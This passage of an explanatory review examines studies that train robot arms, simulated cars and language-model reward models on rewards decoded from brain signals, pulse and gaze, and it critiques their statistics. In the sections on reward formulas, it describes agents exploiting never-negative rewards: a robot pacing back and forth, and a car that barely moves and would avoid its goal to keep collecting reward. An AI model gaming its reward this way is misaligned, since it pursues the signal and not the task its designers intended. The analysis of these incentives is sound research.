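EEG looks far better than key presses, especially for wrong moves. Discarding the least active workers improved the key-press results, since workers at the slowest speed had caught only 41.5% of wrong moves before the filtering. But the EEG and key-press groups differed in almost everything else.

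The EEG participants sat in a quiet laboratory, where the experimenters explained the game, had them play it first and told them to stay focused. The online workers got 10 cents for the task and worked unsupervised. Many didn't respond, and even after filtering, someone who ignored nearly half the moves could remain in the results. The comparison therefore reflects differences in motivation as well as in the method of giving feedback.

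The scoring also favours EEG, because it counts a missing key press as an error. Agarwal calls the 53.4% only marginally better than random labelling, but a worker who pressed one of the two keys at random on 80% of moves, and neither key on the rest, would score 40%. More importantly, an agent can ignore a move that nobody judged and lose only some data, while a wrong label misleads it. The decoder behind the EEG figures in the table labelled every move, so all of its errors were wrong labels. It would be fairer to score the workers on the share of their given answers that were right.

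The task was also harder than necessary. People took 539 milliseconds on average to respond to a wrong move and 364 to respond to a correct one, and most said they would want at least 1.5 to 3 seconds per move to label everything comfortably. Having them press a single key only for errors would have cut the presses to about one for every five moves.

The speed results show a limitation of buttons, because at two moves per second the workers caught barely a fifth of the wrong moves. EEG might cope better, since it doesn't require a finger movement. However, the researchers recorded EEG from only two people at that speed, with an accuracy of 84.1%, and Agarwal says the result needs more experiments. EEG's advantage is doubtful at a slower pace, because in the experiment with the dry electrode cap, all three keyboard users trained guides at least as good as the best one trained through EEG.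 A fair test would have the same people watch the same moves, once with the cap and once with the keys, for the same pay.

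## A simulated robot arm and the weight given to the neural reward

The neural reward in the maze experiments faded during training. In 2025, Suzie Kim and co-authors at Korea University published two papers that kept the neural reward's weight fixed throughout training and compared several weights. The largest weight did best in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, from July, but did worse than no neural reward in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, from November. Kim's December thesis, the source of the cereal box example, presents the July experiment again with identical results, so it isn't a third test.

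In both papers, a simulated arm had to carry an object to a goal on a cluttered table. It learned by *Soft Actor-Critic* (SAC), which trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions. SAC maximises the sum of

reward + τ × entropy,

where entropy measures how random the arm's choice of action is and τ sets the size of this bonus. The bonus keeps the arm exploring. SAC also stores each step with its reward and learns from the stored steps many times. This saves data, but a wrong reward then counts again every time the algorithm draws that step.

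### July: the largest weight did best

The July study compared three rewards. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions. The dense reward added points for keeping close to a path the designers had defined in advance. The third reward was the sparse reward plus a weight times the neural reward, 1 − *p*. Training lasted 150,000 steps, with five runs for each of the twelve people's recordings.

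| | Sparse | Sparse + neural | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, first third of training | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Success, middle third | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Success, last third | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Path efficiency, last third | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Deviation from the ideal path, last third | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The rise from 0.00 to 0.39 is too large to be chance if the 60 runs are even roughly independent. The claim that the neural reward performs comparably to the dense one is less well supported. The dense reward doesn't depend on anyone's EEG, so its score of 0.54 may come from only five runs. With a standard deviation of 0.45, the standard error would then be 0.20, and the true gap between the two rewards could be zero or twice the observed 0.15.

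Path efficiency is the length of the ideal path divided by the length of the arm's path. The July study attributes the lower efficiency of the arm trained on the neural reward to its following people's preferences instead of the shortest route. But the arm trained on the sparse reward, with no human feedback, was just as inefficient.

The evidence on weights is weaker, because the study compared 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 only by their total reward over training and gave no success rates. Total reward rose fastest and ended highest at 0.7. The default weight was 0.1, yet that weight "yielded limited progress", so it is unclear which weight produced the success rate of 0.39.

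The paper suggests starting with a low weight on the neural reward and raising it later, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues did in the maze. Raising the weight would give the decoder's persistent mistakes the most influence over the arm's final behaviour.

### November: the largest weight did worst

The November study changed the neural reward to 0.5 − *p* and trained for 250,000 steps. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

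| Weight | Success | Path efficiency | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 0.65 ± 0.24 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 0.69 ± 0.24 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 0.77 ± 0.25 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 0.73 ± 0.27 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

The arm had the fewest successes and the fewest collisions at a weight of 0.5. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* concludes that too strong a neural reward makes the arm overly cautious, and suggests this caution could be useful where safety matters most.

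The standard deviations are too large to support this. The difference in collisions between no neural reward and a weight of 0.5 is 0.68. The article doesn't state how many results each average covers, but even with 60 independent runs per weight, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.3. Detecting a real difference of 0.68 by the standard used earlier would take more than 4,000 runs per weight.

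The number of collisions also doesn't fall steadily as the weight increases. It is higher than the baseline at weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The paper concludes that small to moderate weights reduced collisions, but in its own figures only a weight of 0.3 reduced them, by 0.13.

A lower average isn't necessarily safer, either. Collisions can't be negative, so an average of 1.86 with a standard deviation of 15 means that a few results were very bad. One episode in 67 with about 125 collisions, and none in the others, would give the same two numbers. Without the neural reward, the equivalent is one episode in 15 with 38 collisions. On that reading, a weight of 0.5 didn't make the arm more cautious in the usual sense, because fewer episodes had collisions but those that did had many more.

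Wide detours are also hard to reconcile with the arm's path efficiency, which was higher at a weight of 0.5 than without the neural reward. An over-cautious arm could instead have barely moved, which would also keep its path short. The arm's distance from the obstacles and the time it spent still would help to test these explanations, but the article reports neither.

The success rates are only slightly more informative. A success rate that averages 0.37 can't have a standard deviation above 0.48, and this one has 0.45, so most of the individual results must have been close to 0 or 1. A few lucky runs could easily move the average. With 20 independent runs per weight, five equally good weights would be expected to range from about 0.17 to 0.39 by chance, which is almost exactly the range in the table, though chance would be a poor explanation if there were 60 runs per weight.

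A weight of 0.5 may well be worse than 0.3, but showing this would take about 36 independent runs of each. The claim that 0.5 is worse than no neural reward is close to a guess, and showing it would take about 240 runs of each.

The paper also suggests that a large weight amplifies the decoder's noise and obscures the task reward. This would lower the success rate whether or not the arm became more careful.

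### Why the two papers may disagree

The two neural rewards differ only by a constant:

1 − *p* = (0.5 − *p*) + 0.5.

If *p* is 0.2 for one movement and 0.8 for another, the July formula gives rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, and the November formula gives +0.3 and −0.3, a gap of 0.6 in both cases. But the July formula never gives a negative reward, so an arm that could prolong an episode would gain from every extra step, like the robot that paced back and forth.

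The November formula reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. In the EEG recordings, 35% of the trials were errors. If *p* also averages 0.35, the arm receives 0.455 per step with the July formula and a weight of 0.7, and 0.075 with the November formula and a weight of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, these rewards would add up to about 45 and 7.5, respectively, over an endless episode.

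This probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The July study trained for 150 episodes of 1,000 steps and reports exactly 150,000 steps, so no episode can have ended early. Because the episodes were all the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's total reward. If delivering the can had ended the episode, a weight of 0.7 should also have discouraged delivery the most, but that weight did best. The November study doesn't give its episode length, so the constant could still have had some effect there.

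A more likely reason is the difference between the baselines. In July, the arm without a neural reward never learned the task, so even a very noisy extra reward had no learning to disrupt. In November, that arm succeeded 22% of the time, perhaps because it trained for 100,000 steps longer or because the task was easier. A noisy neural reward could then disrupt what the arm was able to learn without it.

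The weights in the two papers may not be comparable, because neither paper states the size of its task reward. A weight of 0.5 is large if success is worth 1 point and tiny if it is worth 1,000. Both papers compare the weights by total reward, but only the November one also gives success rates. Of the two weights tested in both papers, 0.4 did better than 0.1 in the July paper but worse in the November one. The November difference in success rate is only 0.07, well within the noise.

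The November study cites the July one but doesn't discuss the apparent conflict between them. Training both formulas on the same task, with the same weights and number of steps, would show whether the conflict is real.

### The people who watched a different robot

Nobody watched either arm. The EEG recordings came from *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018), which collected them for an unrelated purpose. A white square appeared left of, right of or above the centre of a screen, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key. A small humanoid robot called NAO then took 130 milliseconds to turn its head towards the square or, on the error trials, away from it. In a second task, a cursor on the screen moved instead of the robot's head.

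Ehrlich and Cheng analysed data from eleven of their thirteen participants. The cursor and robot tasks differed only in what moved. Decoders trained separately on each person's data were 90.6% accurate for the cursor but only 69.0% for the robot. The hit rates give a J of 0.80 for the cursor and 0.37 for the robot, so an agent would need about 2 trials per action to learn from the cursor decoders and about 20 to learn from the robot decoders.

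Decoders also transferred badly between the cursor and robot tasks. One trained on the cursor and tested on the robot was still 68.3% accurate, but it detected only 35% of the robot's errors, and J fell to 0.21. Ehrlich and Cheng advise against reusing a decoder in a new task without recalibrating it. Their two tasks, watching a cursor and watching a robot turn its head, are much more alike than either is to watching an arm carry a can past a cereal box.

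The accuracies of 70–90% in the July paper are therefore surprisingly high, since its decoders had no data from the person they were tested on. EEGNet may be better than the linear classifier in the original study. Plain accuracy also overstates how well these decoders work, because a decoder that always outputs "correct" would score 65%.

Another possible reason is the coloured frame that appeared around the square about 330 milliseconds after the robot's head began to turn, green if the turn had been correct and red if it had been wrong. Ehrlich and Cheng used the EEG from 100 to 600 milliseconds, which includes only the start of the response to the frame. The Korea University decoders used two-second windows aligned to the feedback, which include all of it, so they may have learned to recognise the response to a red frame as well as the response to a wrong head turn. A decoder can't use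 the response to a frame in the robot arm task, because no frame appears when the arm passes too close to a bottle.

The recordings are an even worse fit for learning preferences. In the July study, the arm is meant to keep the distance from obstacles that people find comfortable, even if the route is longer. In the recordings, everyone could agree that a head turn away from the square was wrong. Ehrlich and Cheng leave open whether their results extend to actions whose correctness depends on a person's own interpretation.

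### Which recording went with which movement

Whether a replayed signal can teach the arm depends on how the software chooses a recording for each movement. Kim writes only that a streaming buffer fed "time-aligned epochs" (windows of EEG) to the decoder. The November study adds that the windows were streamed one after another. None of the three works gives a rule for choosing the decoder's recording based on what the arm had just done.

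The importance of such a rule is easy to calculate. Suppose the software pairs a share *a* of the arm's wrong movements with error recordings, and a share *b* of its correct movements. The decoder flags a wrong movement with probability *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR, and a correct one with the same expression using *b*. The difference between the two is

effective margin = (*a* − *b*) × J.

If the recordings play in order, *a* and *b* are both about 0.35. The effective margin is then zero, so even a decoder that was right about every head turn would give no information about the arm.

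If the software has a perfect rule for recognising wrong movements, *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and the effective margin is J. But the designer has to write that rule, such as "wrong if the gripper is within five centimetres of an obstacle". The neural reward is then the designer's rule with noise added. The arm can't learn any preference from it that the rule leaves out, and the designer could have used the rule directly as the reward. The dense reward in the July study was a rule of this kind, and it gave the higher average success rate.

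Some results are weak evidence that the software did use a rule. The July paper reports that the simulated arm generally performed better for people with more accurate decoders, which shouldn't happen if the recordings had nothing to do with the arm's movements. However, it doesn't quantify this relationship, and both papers emphasise that the arm also learned well from people with weak decoders. They present this as robustness, but it would be equally expected if the decoder's output didn't matter.

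A signal unrelated to the arm's movements could still raise the success rate. An arm that is penalised for collisions and never reaches the goal may learn to keep still. Random rewards temporarily favour some movements, so the arm tries them and may reach the goal by accident. A simple control would be to repeat the training with the recordings in shuffled order. If the arm learned as well as before, the brain signals would have contributed nothing. Neither paper reports this test.

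The decoder's published online accuracy doesn't help either. Calculating it requires a correct label for each window. If those labels came from the original recording, the accuracy measures how well the decoder detects wrong head turns, and it would be the same whatever the arm was doing.

Replaying EEG also changes the kind of mistakes the decoder makes. Ehrlich and Cheng recorded 500 trials per person in each task. If every one of the arm's 150,000 steps received a decoded reward, each robot trial would have to be used about 300 times. The decoder gives the same output each time a trial is replayed, but a misread trial may follow a different movement each time. The decoder's mistakes would then average out over many movements, as they did for the simulated car. With a live observer, the decoder might misread the person's response to one kind of movement every time.

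A live version would have a timing problem too. At 20 steps a second, a two-second window would span 40 steps, so a single reaction to a near miss would lower the reward for dozens of movements, including the one that corrected the mistake. The total length would be manageable, since the arm would complete 150,000 steps in just over two hours, which a person could watch over a few sessions.

The papers therefore show, at most, that a simulated arm can learn from a reward as noisy as a decoded brain signal. They contain no evidence about what people want from this arm, because nobody watched it move while their brain signals were being recorded.

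### An arm with live observers

Two years earlier, Vukelić and colleagues had people watch the arm they were training. The decoded signal trained a guide instead of entering the reward, so there was no neural-reward weight to tune. The study avoided the matching problem because each window of EEG followed the movement that the decoder was evaluating, so *a* was 1 and *b* was 0.

The study first compared two types of electrode cap. Sixteen people watched a simulated seven-jointed arm make 500 moves, of which 20% were wrong. Nine wore a cap with conductive gel and seven wore one with dry electrodes, which takes less time to prepare.

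| Decoder | Gel, 64 electrodes (AUC) | Gel, 16 electrodes (AUC) | Dry, 20 electrodes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Riemannian classifier | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The Riemannian classifier compares how the signals at different electrodes vary together. Every decoder did worse with the dry cap than with the gel cap, but different people wore the two caps, so differences between the wearers may explain some of the gap. Reducing the gel cap from 64 electrodes to 16 did not change EEGNet's performance.

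Three people then trained the arm live with the dry cap, and their decoders had an average AUC of 0.65. By the conversion used for the car, the drop in AUC from 0.84 to 0.65 lowers the best balanced accuracy from about 76% to about 61% and raises the number of trials needed per action from about 9 to about 65.

Three people are too few to establish that live decoding is this much worse. The live decoders also learned from only 280 moves each, and half the calibration moves were wrong instead of a fifth. But in the first experiment, EEGNet oddly scored almost exactly the same on its training data as on the test data, 0.838 against 0.836 with the dry cap. The other decoders all did clearly worse on the test data, as is normal. Strong safeguards against overfitting could explain EEGNet's result, but so could a failure to reset the network between test rounds. In that case, it would already have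 trained on the test trials, and the first experiment's accuracies would be too high.

The feedback was live only while the guide was learning from its 1,000 labels. The arm then learned from a sparse task reward using *deep deterministic policy gradient*, an algorithm that, like SAC, reuses stored experience. The guide's share of the decisions fell to zero by step 125,000.

Two of the three people who guided the arm by EEG eventually did about as well as those who used a keyboard. The keyboard group got the arm to the goal earlier in training, although by long routes at first. Vukelić and colleagues conclude that EEG is a viable alternative when a person can't give deliberate feedback. The results show that it can work, but three people per group are too few to tell how often it would.

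Although participants watched the arm live, a rule written by the designers again defined what counted as an error. The green arrow pointed along a planner's shortest route, so a participant who would have liked the arm to keep further from the wall had no reason to react to a move that followed the arrow. The labels measured how well people noticed a mismatch with the planner, not which moves they preferred.

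### After 2025

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a version of the Korea University experiment in which people watch the arm while it learns. Live decoding itself has been done, though. Ehrlich and Cheng describe a follow-up in which error potentials decoded live changed how the same NAO robot used its gaze. The 2026 review by Achanccaray and colleagues includes what seems to be this system, a game in which people guessed which of three objects the robot had chosen, and reports an improvement of about 34–57% from the error signal. The robot had only a few gaze patterns to choose from.

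More recent systems have mostly worked offline. *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* uses the error potential as a reward for an agent that learns which action a person's imagined hand movement stands for. Its tests used existing recordings, some of them from a modified game of Snake. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) replaces EEG with a measure of blood flow in the brain, but it also learns from a limited set of earlier recordings.

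Zhuang and colleagues trained a network to predict drivers' brain responses from road images. A similar network could match responses to the arm's actions without keeping a person in the loop, by predicting from the positions of the arm and the obstacles whether an observer would object. Training it would require recordings from people who had watched this arm pass objects at different distances, which the head-turning experiment can't provide.

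## Rewards from blood flow, pulse and gaze

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures changes in blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, by shining infrared light through the forehead. Movement disrupts it less than it disrupts EEG, but blood flow takes several seconds to respond to an event, whereas an error potential appears within one second. Pulse and gaze are easier to record than fNIRS or EEG, and researchers have used both to build rewards.

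### Decoding an agent's performance from blood flow

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people with an fNIRS headband. The agent was a simulated robot arm moving a block, a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander, or the bird in Flappy Bird. Participants either watched or controlled the agent for two to five minutes per task.

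When participants watched, the agent started each episode by playing well, and at a random point the software could make it fail for the rest of the episode. In a "suboptimal" failure, the arm moved smoothly to the wrong place. In a "worst-case" failure, it jerked about or threw the block. The decoders had to tell good play from bad, or distinguish all three levels.

| Decoder tested on | Two levels (F1) | Three levels (F1) |
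|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | 67% | 46% |
| New people | 49% | 29% |
| New people, after fine-tuning | 55% | 41% |
| Chance | 50% | 33% |

The last two rows of results are averages over the six combinations of task and role. Without data from the new person, the decoders did no better than chance. Santaniello and colleagues report that fine-tuning on about 20% of that person's data raised F1 by 17% and 41%. These are relative gains, equal to about 6 and 12 percentage points. The first relative gain is closer to 13% when calculated from the published averages.

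The researchers balanced the classes, so F1 should be close to balanced accuracy. By the earlier formula, an agent would then need about 24 trials per action with the 67% decoder and about 300 with the 55% one.

Santaniello and colleagues also trained decoders to estimate how far each action was from a good one, measured as its average difference from the choices of ten near-optimal policies. For people in the training data, the decoders explained 77% of the variation in this distance when participants watched and 81% when they played. Results for new people were best when they played Lunar Lander, where the decoders explained 1% of the variation before fine-tuning and 23% after fine-tuning on 30% of the person's data.

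The figures for familiar people may be too high. The decoders used windows of 5–7 seconds, starting every one or two seconds, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. The article doesn't describe any step to prevent overlapping windows from being split between the training and test sets. If they were split this way, a decoder could score well by matching a test window to a nearly identical training window and copying its label. This would help explain why decoders that could barely separate good play from bad seemed to estimate the exact distance so well.

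### What a late response does to credit assignment

Working out which action deserves a reward or penalty is called *credit assignment*. An earlier report on the project, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), puts the delay of the blood response at about 5–7 seconds. If a robot makes one move per second, a peak in the signal could be a response to any of the moves made five to seven seconds earlier.

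Suppose the designer rewards each move with the average of the readings taken five, six and seven seconds later. Only one of those readings concerns that move, so the expected reward gap between a correct and a wrong move falls from 2J to 2J/3. If the noise in the readings is independent, averaging also cuts the variance to a third. The number of trials needed then triples, because it depends on the variance divided by the square of the gap. But blood flow changes slowly, so consecutive readings share much of their noise. If they shared all of it, the agent would need nine times as many trials. With the 67% decoder, the agent would need roughly 70 to 210 trials per action instead of 24.

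More trials help only if the agent's moves around a mistake vary. Suppose a robot always turns back five seconds after a wrong turn. The person's response to the wrong turn peaks as the robot corrects it, so software that ignores the delay in the response will penalise the correction every time.

The robot could wait 15 seconds between moves to let each response pass, but a person would then judge only 240 moves an hour, compared with 1,800 at one move every two seconds.

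The fNIRS decoders avoided this problem by learning to detect that an agent had been failing for several seconds. Each window took its label from its last moment, and a mistake made at that moment could not yet have affected the blood flow. The labels were still usable because every action after the start of a failure had the same label until the episode ended. Decoders trained this way are better suited to scoring a stretch of behaviour than a single move.

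### A robot trained on the recordings

The 2025 work did not train an agent, but the same group did in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, using recordings from 21 people. As of October 2026, no agent appears to have learned from this signal live.

The agent had to use a simulated arm to pick up a block and place it at a goal. It first learned from the recorded moves, then kept learning by trial and error without brain data. The comparison agent learned from the same moves without the decoded signal, so any difference between the two agents came from the signal or the way the software used it.

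The researchers tried adding the signal to three numbers: the reward, the estimated value of a move, and the priority that determines how often the algorithm replays a move. In each case, the software multiplied the typical number for moves of the predicted quality by the decoder's confidence and added the product to the existing number. For example, if good moves typically have a value of −5 and bad ones −15, a "bad" label with 70% confidence lowers the estimate by 10.5, and a "good" label with the same confidence lowers it by 3.5. A further factor scaled the result.

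Changing the values consistently helped the arm learn faster. Changing the priorities helped a little, and changing the reward had little or no effect. The article suggests that the values influence the policy most directly. It describes the weak result for rewards as consistent with the July 2025 robot-arm study from Korea University, but that study reported a large gain from adding a neural reward to a sparse one.

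The signal helped most at the very start of training. Once the arm succeeded in more than 20% of attempts, adding the recordings brought no benefit. Each learning curve averages only five runs. The main comparison also used the best scaling factor found, which favours the agents that had a scaling factor to tune.

When the researchers flipped some of the decoder's labels at random, the gains shrank as the errors increased, so the labels mattered. But the decoder had trained on data from all the available participants, possibly including the windows it then labelled for the arm. A decoder that had memorised the correct labels would have produced the same result. Using only decoders trained on other people would show whether the gains came from the blood signal, and the 2025 results suggest that most of the gain would disappear.

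The new decoders used four-second windows. If these still ended at the move being judged, they missed the peak of the response to it. The article leaves the delay to future work. It also notes that its labels measure whether a move was close to optimal, which may differ from what the participant thought of it.

### A car rewarded by a predicted pulse

In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used the pulse as an early warning of danger. Fear diverts blood away from the skin, so each heartbeat produces a smaller pulse in the finger. In one recording, the pulse shrank for about 15 seconds around a collision, starting before the driver hit the wall, whereas a collision penalty arrives only after the crash.

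Four people each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. An eight-layer neural network learned to predict the size of the pulse from the view ahead, on a scale from 0 (most aroused) to 1 (calmest). The trained network then supplied an extra reward to a car that was learning to drive by deep Q-learning:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse.

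No pulse was recorded at this stage. The network gave each view a reward immediately, so the car's rewards were not delayed, but the training data already included any delay between a view and the driver's response.

McDuff and Kapoor tested three task rewards: speed, distance from the start, and 10 points for reaching a goal. A collision cost 10 points and ended the episode. They varied λ from 0 (only the pulse) to 1 (only the task), with ten training runs per setting. In all three tasks, the agent learned faster from a mixture than from either reward alone. Values of λ around 0.25, which give the pulse about three-quarters of the weight, worked best.

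With too much weight on the pulse, the car learned to avoid collisions sooner but barely moved. The predicted pulse is never negative, so the car gained reward at every step it survived, much like the robot that paced back and forth. At λ = 0 the formula has no collision penalty, but the car still loses all its future pulse rewards if it crashes.

Even at the best weight, λ = 0.25, some of this incentive remains in the goal task. Reaching the goal is worth 2.5 points. If the predicted pulse is 0.6, each step earns 0.45, so six calm steps are worth more than the goal. If reaching the goal ends the episode, a car that learned to maximize this reward perfectly would avoid the goal.

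McDuff and Kapoor also tried reducing the pulse's weight as 1/*N*, where *N* is the episode number. The weight had fallen to 10% by the tenth episode, yet in the speed task the car survived longer per episode than with a fixed λ of 0.25. They attribute this to the car learning not to crash at the very beginning.

To find out whether the network had only learned to measure the distance to the wall, they replaced its output with 1 − e^(−distance). The car did worse with this formula. But the formula already reaches 0.95 at a distance of three units, so it barely changes until the car is close to the wall. A formula with a longer range would have been a fairer comparison.

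The network's accuracy is also less certain than it looks. The reported results use the network trained on the first driver, which had an average prediction error of 0.189. Random guesses had an error 0.150 higher. If those guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.178, slightly lower than the network's. The network trained on all four drivers did beat this constant guess, with an error of 0.115 against about 0.149. McDuff and Kapoor report that the other networks gave similar driving results, but the first driver's network may have helped the car for reasons that had little to do with that driver's pulse.

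### Eye movements in reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that scores answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. The difference between the two scores gives the predicted probability of the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

A 1-point difference in score corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. The model's accuracy is the share of new pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

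*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) added predicted reading times to a reward model's input. A separate network, trained on recordings of people reading other texts, predicted how long a reader would look at each word. The reward model received these predictions either alongside the text or added to its internal representation of each word.

*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same predictor but spread each word's reading time over the neighbouring words, because people also take in words next to the one they are looking at. The table shows results for one base model, Llama-3-8B, given the reading times alongside the text. The ± figures are standard deviations between training runs.

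| Reward model | OASST1 accuracy | HelpSteer2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, 2024 | 65.5 ± 2.1% | 53.3 ± 0.8% |
| With generated gaze, 2024 | 69.3 ± 0.6% | 59.1 ± 0.2% |
| With generated gaze, 2026 | 69.2 ± 4.9% | 59.5 ± 3.7% |
| With generated gaze spread over neighbours, 2026 | 74.8 ± 1.3% | 62.6 ± 1.7% |

Generated gaze therefore added about 4–6 percentage points over text alone, and spreading it added another 3–6 points. The 2026 study didn't include a text-only model, so its gains are measured against the earlier gaze method. On a third dataset, UltraFeedback, spreading the gaze raised accuracy from 65.7% to 74.2%.

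The two studies report nearly the same average accuracy for the original method, but its accuracy varied many times more between runs in the 2026 study. That study ran each version six times, while the 2024 study ran each version three times. If the larger variation is typical, three runs are too few to establish a gain of 4 points. The 2024 test sets were also small, at 416 and 364 pairs.

The largest relative gain in the 2024 study is 47% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The text-only model was right 41% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, and adding gaze raised its accuracy to 60.5%.

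It isn't obvious why generated gaze would help. The predictor reads the same text as the reward model, so it adds no information about who read the answer or what they thought of it. It may point the reward model towards words that readers usually dwell on. The extra trainable layers might also help by themselves. Replacing the reading times with random numbers would test this.

Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading the predicted reading times helps partly by smoothing out errors in them. The 2026 results suggest that resemblance to human vision isn't the main reason it helps. Readers of English take in more to the right of the word they are looking at than to the left, but a fixed spread four times wider on the right, close to this pattern, reached only 71.5% accuracy on OASST1. A version that spread the reading time equally in both directions reached 74.2%, almost as accurate as one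 that learned a separate width for each side (74.8%).

Recorded gaze is less common. *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (Kiegeland et al., 2024) uses eye-tracking data as feedback to tune a language model to write with a chosen sentiment, and reports that the data were useful. *AlEYEgnment* (2025) combines human and generated gaze and reports better judgements of whether sentences are grammatical, which is a narrower task than predicting which answer people prefer.

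In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read pairs of answers and chose between them. These movements differed between preferred and rejected answers. Unlike generated reading times, the recordings could carry information about an individual's choice, as the gaze measurements did for the simulated car's passengers.

A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model, and the 2024 gaze study left language model training to future work. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) trained language models with predicted gaze in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*. They added gaze to the reward model and also used it to divide the score for a whole answer among its words. For example, a word that accounts for 5% of the predicted reading time could receive 5% of the score. They report faster training with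 equal or slightly better final performance.

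## Where the decoded signal departs from what the person wants

Even if a decoder detected every error potential and never raised a false alarm, an agent trained on its output would learn to avoid whatever triggers error potentials, which may differ from what the person wants it to avoid. People also react to harmless surprises, and they may not consider a move a mistake even if the experimenter labels it one.

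### Errors and surprises

*On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* describes a theory in which the early dip of the error potential appears whenever an expected event fails to occur, whether the outcome is better or worse than expected. Errors are rare in most experiments, and therefore unexpected, so such a signal would look like an error detector.

*Surprise and Error* (Wessel, Danielmeier and colleagues, 2012) compared the brain's response to errors with its response to surprises that weren't errors. Nineteen people pressed a button to identify the middle letter in a row of five. A triangle usually followed each response, but a picture of an everyday object occasionally followed a correct one. The software matched the number of pictures to each person's number of errors, about 13% of trials. The researchers isolated the source in the EEG that best explained the response to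 errors, and found that it also contributed to the response to the pictures.

In that experiment, the dip for people's own errors came within 100 milliseconds of the button press, and the dip for pictures came 200–400 milliseconds after the picture. But when people watch a machine make a mistake, the dip comes at about 260 milliseconds or later, so timing would help less in telling a mistake from a surprise.

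In *Lesions to the prefrontal performance-monitoring network disrupt neural processing and adaptive behaviors*, Wessel, Klein and colleagues found that healthy people slowed down after both errors and surprises, while patients with damage to the performance-monitoring network slowed down after neither.

A person training a robot watches another agent's errors. In Albrecht and Bellebaum's *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* (2020), 33 people watched a player (in fact fictitious) choose which of two shells hid a ball. The observers could always see the ball. In half the trials, the ball changed shells in a way the player would almost certainly miss, so the observers expected him to choose wrongly. In an earlier version of this game, Kobza and Bellebaum found a larger dip in the observers' brain signal when the player was unexpectedly right than when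 he made the expected mistake.

The 2020 study only partly supports that result. A dip at about 160 milliseconds was larger for less expected actions, but the effect was small, and the researchers analysed this dip only after noticing it in the data. They had predicted the effect for a later dip, at about 335 milliseconds, but that dip didn't vary with how expected the action was. It was larger for errors only when the shells moved fast.

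A signal that measured only surprise would be a bad reward. In information theory, an event with probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits. If an agent is wrong on 20% of its moves, an error carries 2.3 bits and a correct move 0.3. If it is wrong on 50%, both carry 1 bit, so the signal can't separate them. If it is wrong on 80%, as an untrained agent can easily be, correct moves are more surprising than errors, and the agent would lose reward for making them.

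In *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures*, Pezzetta, Nicolardi and colleagues (2018) found that this reversal doesn't happen, as people in virtual reality still responded to observed errors when errors were more common than correct actions. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues give the error rate as 80%, but note that the researchers didn't compare decoder performance at different error rates. They also cite a comparison by Chavarriaga and Millán in which the peaks were less prominent at a 40% error rate than at 20%. Agarwal's decoder was about equally accurate at those two rates, so the weaker peaks may not matter much in practice.

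Research on feedback about people's own choices also suggests that the dip reflects both how bad and how unexpected an outcome is. San Martín (2012), in *Event-related potential studies of outcome processing and feedback-guided learning*, notes that the dip after such feedback tends to be larger for bad outcomes. Of the 59 studies in the systematic review *Event-Related Potentials in Relation to Risk-Taking* that reported a difference between losses and gains, 55 found a larger dip for losses. *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement* measured both influences and found that the dip grew when feedback was "wrong" and when it was unexpected, with wrongness having the larger effect. However, *Differential effects of social feedback valence and self-relevance on brain responses* found that when the feedback was other people's opinions,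 the dip was larger for anything unexpected, regardless of whether it was better or worse than expected.

Error potentials carry information about whether the agent made a mistake. An agent that learns to avoid triggering them should avoid mistakes, but it will probably also avoid some harmless surprises.

### Large errors, slow errors and lapses of attention

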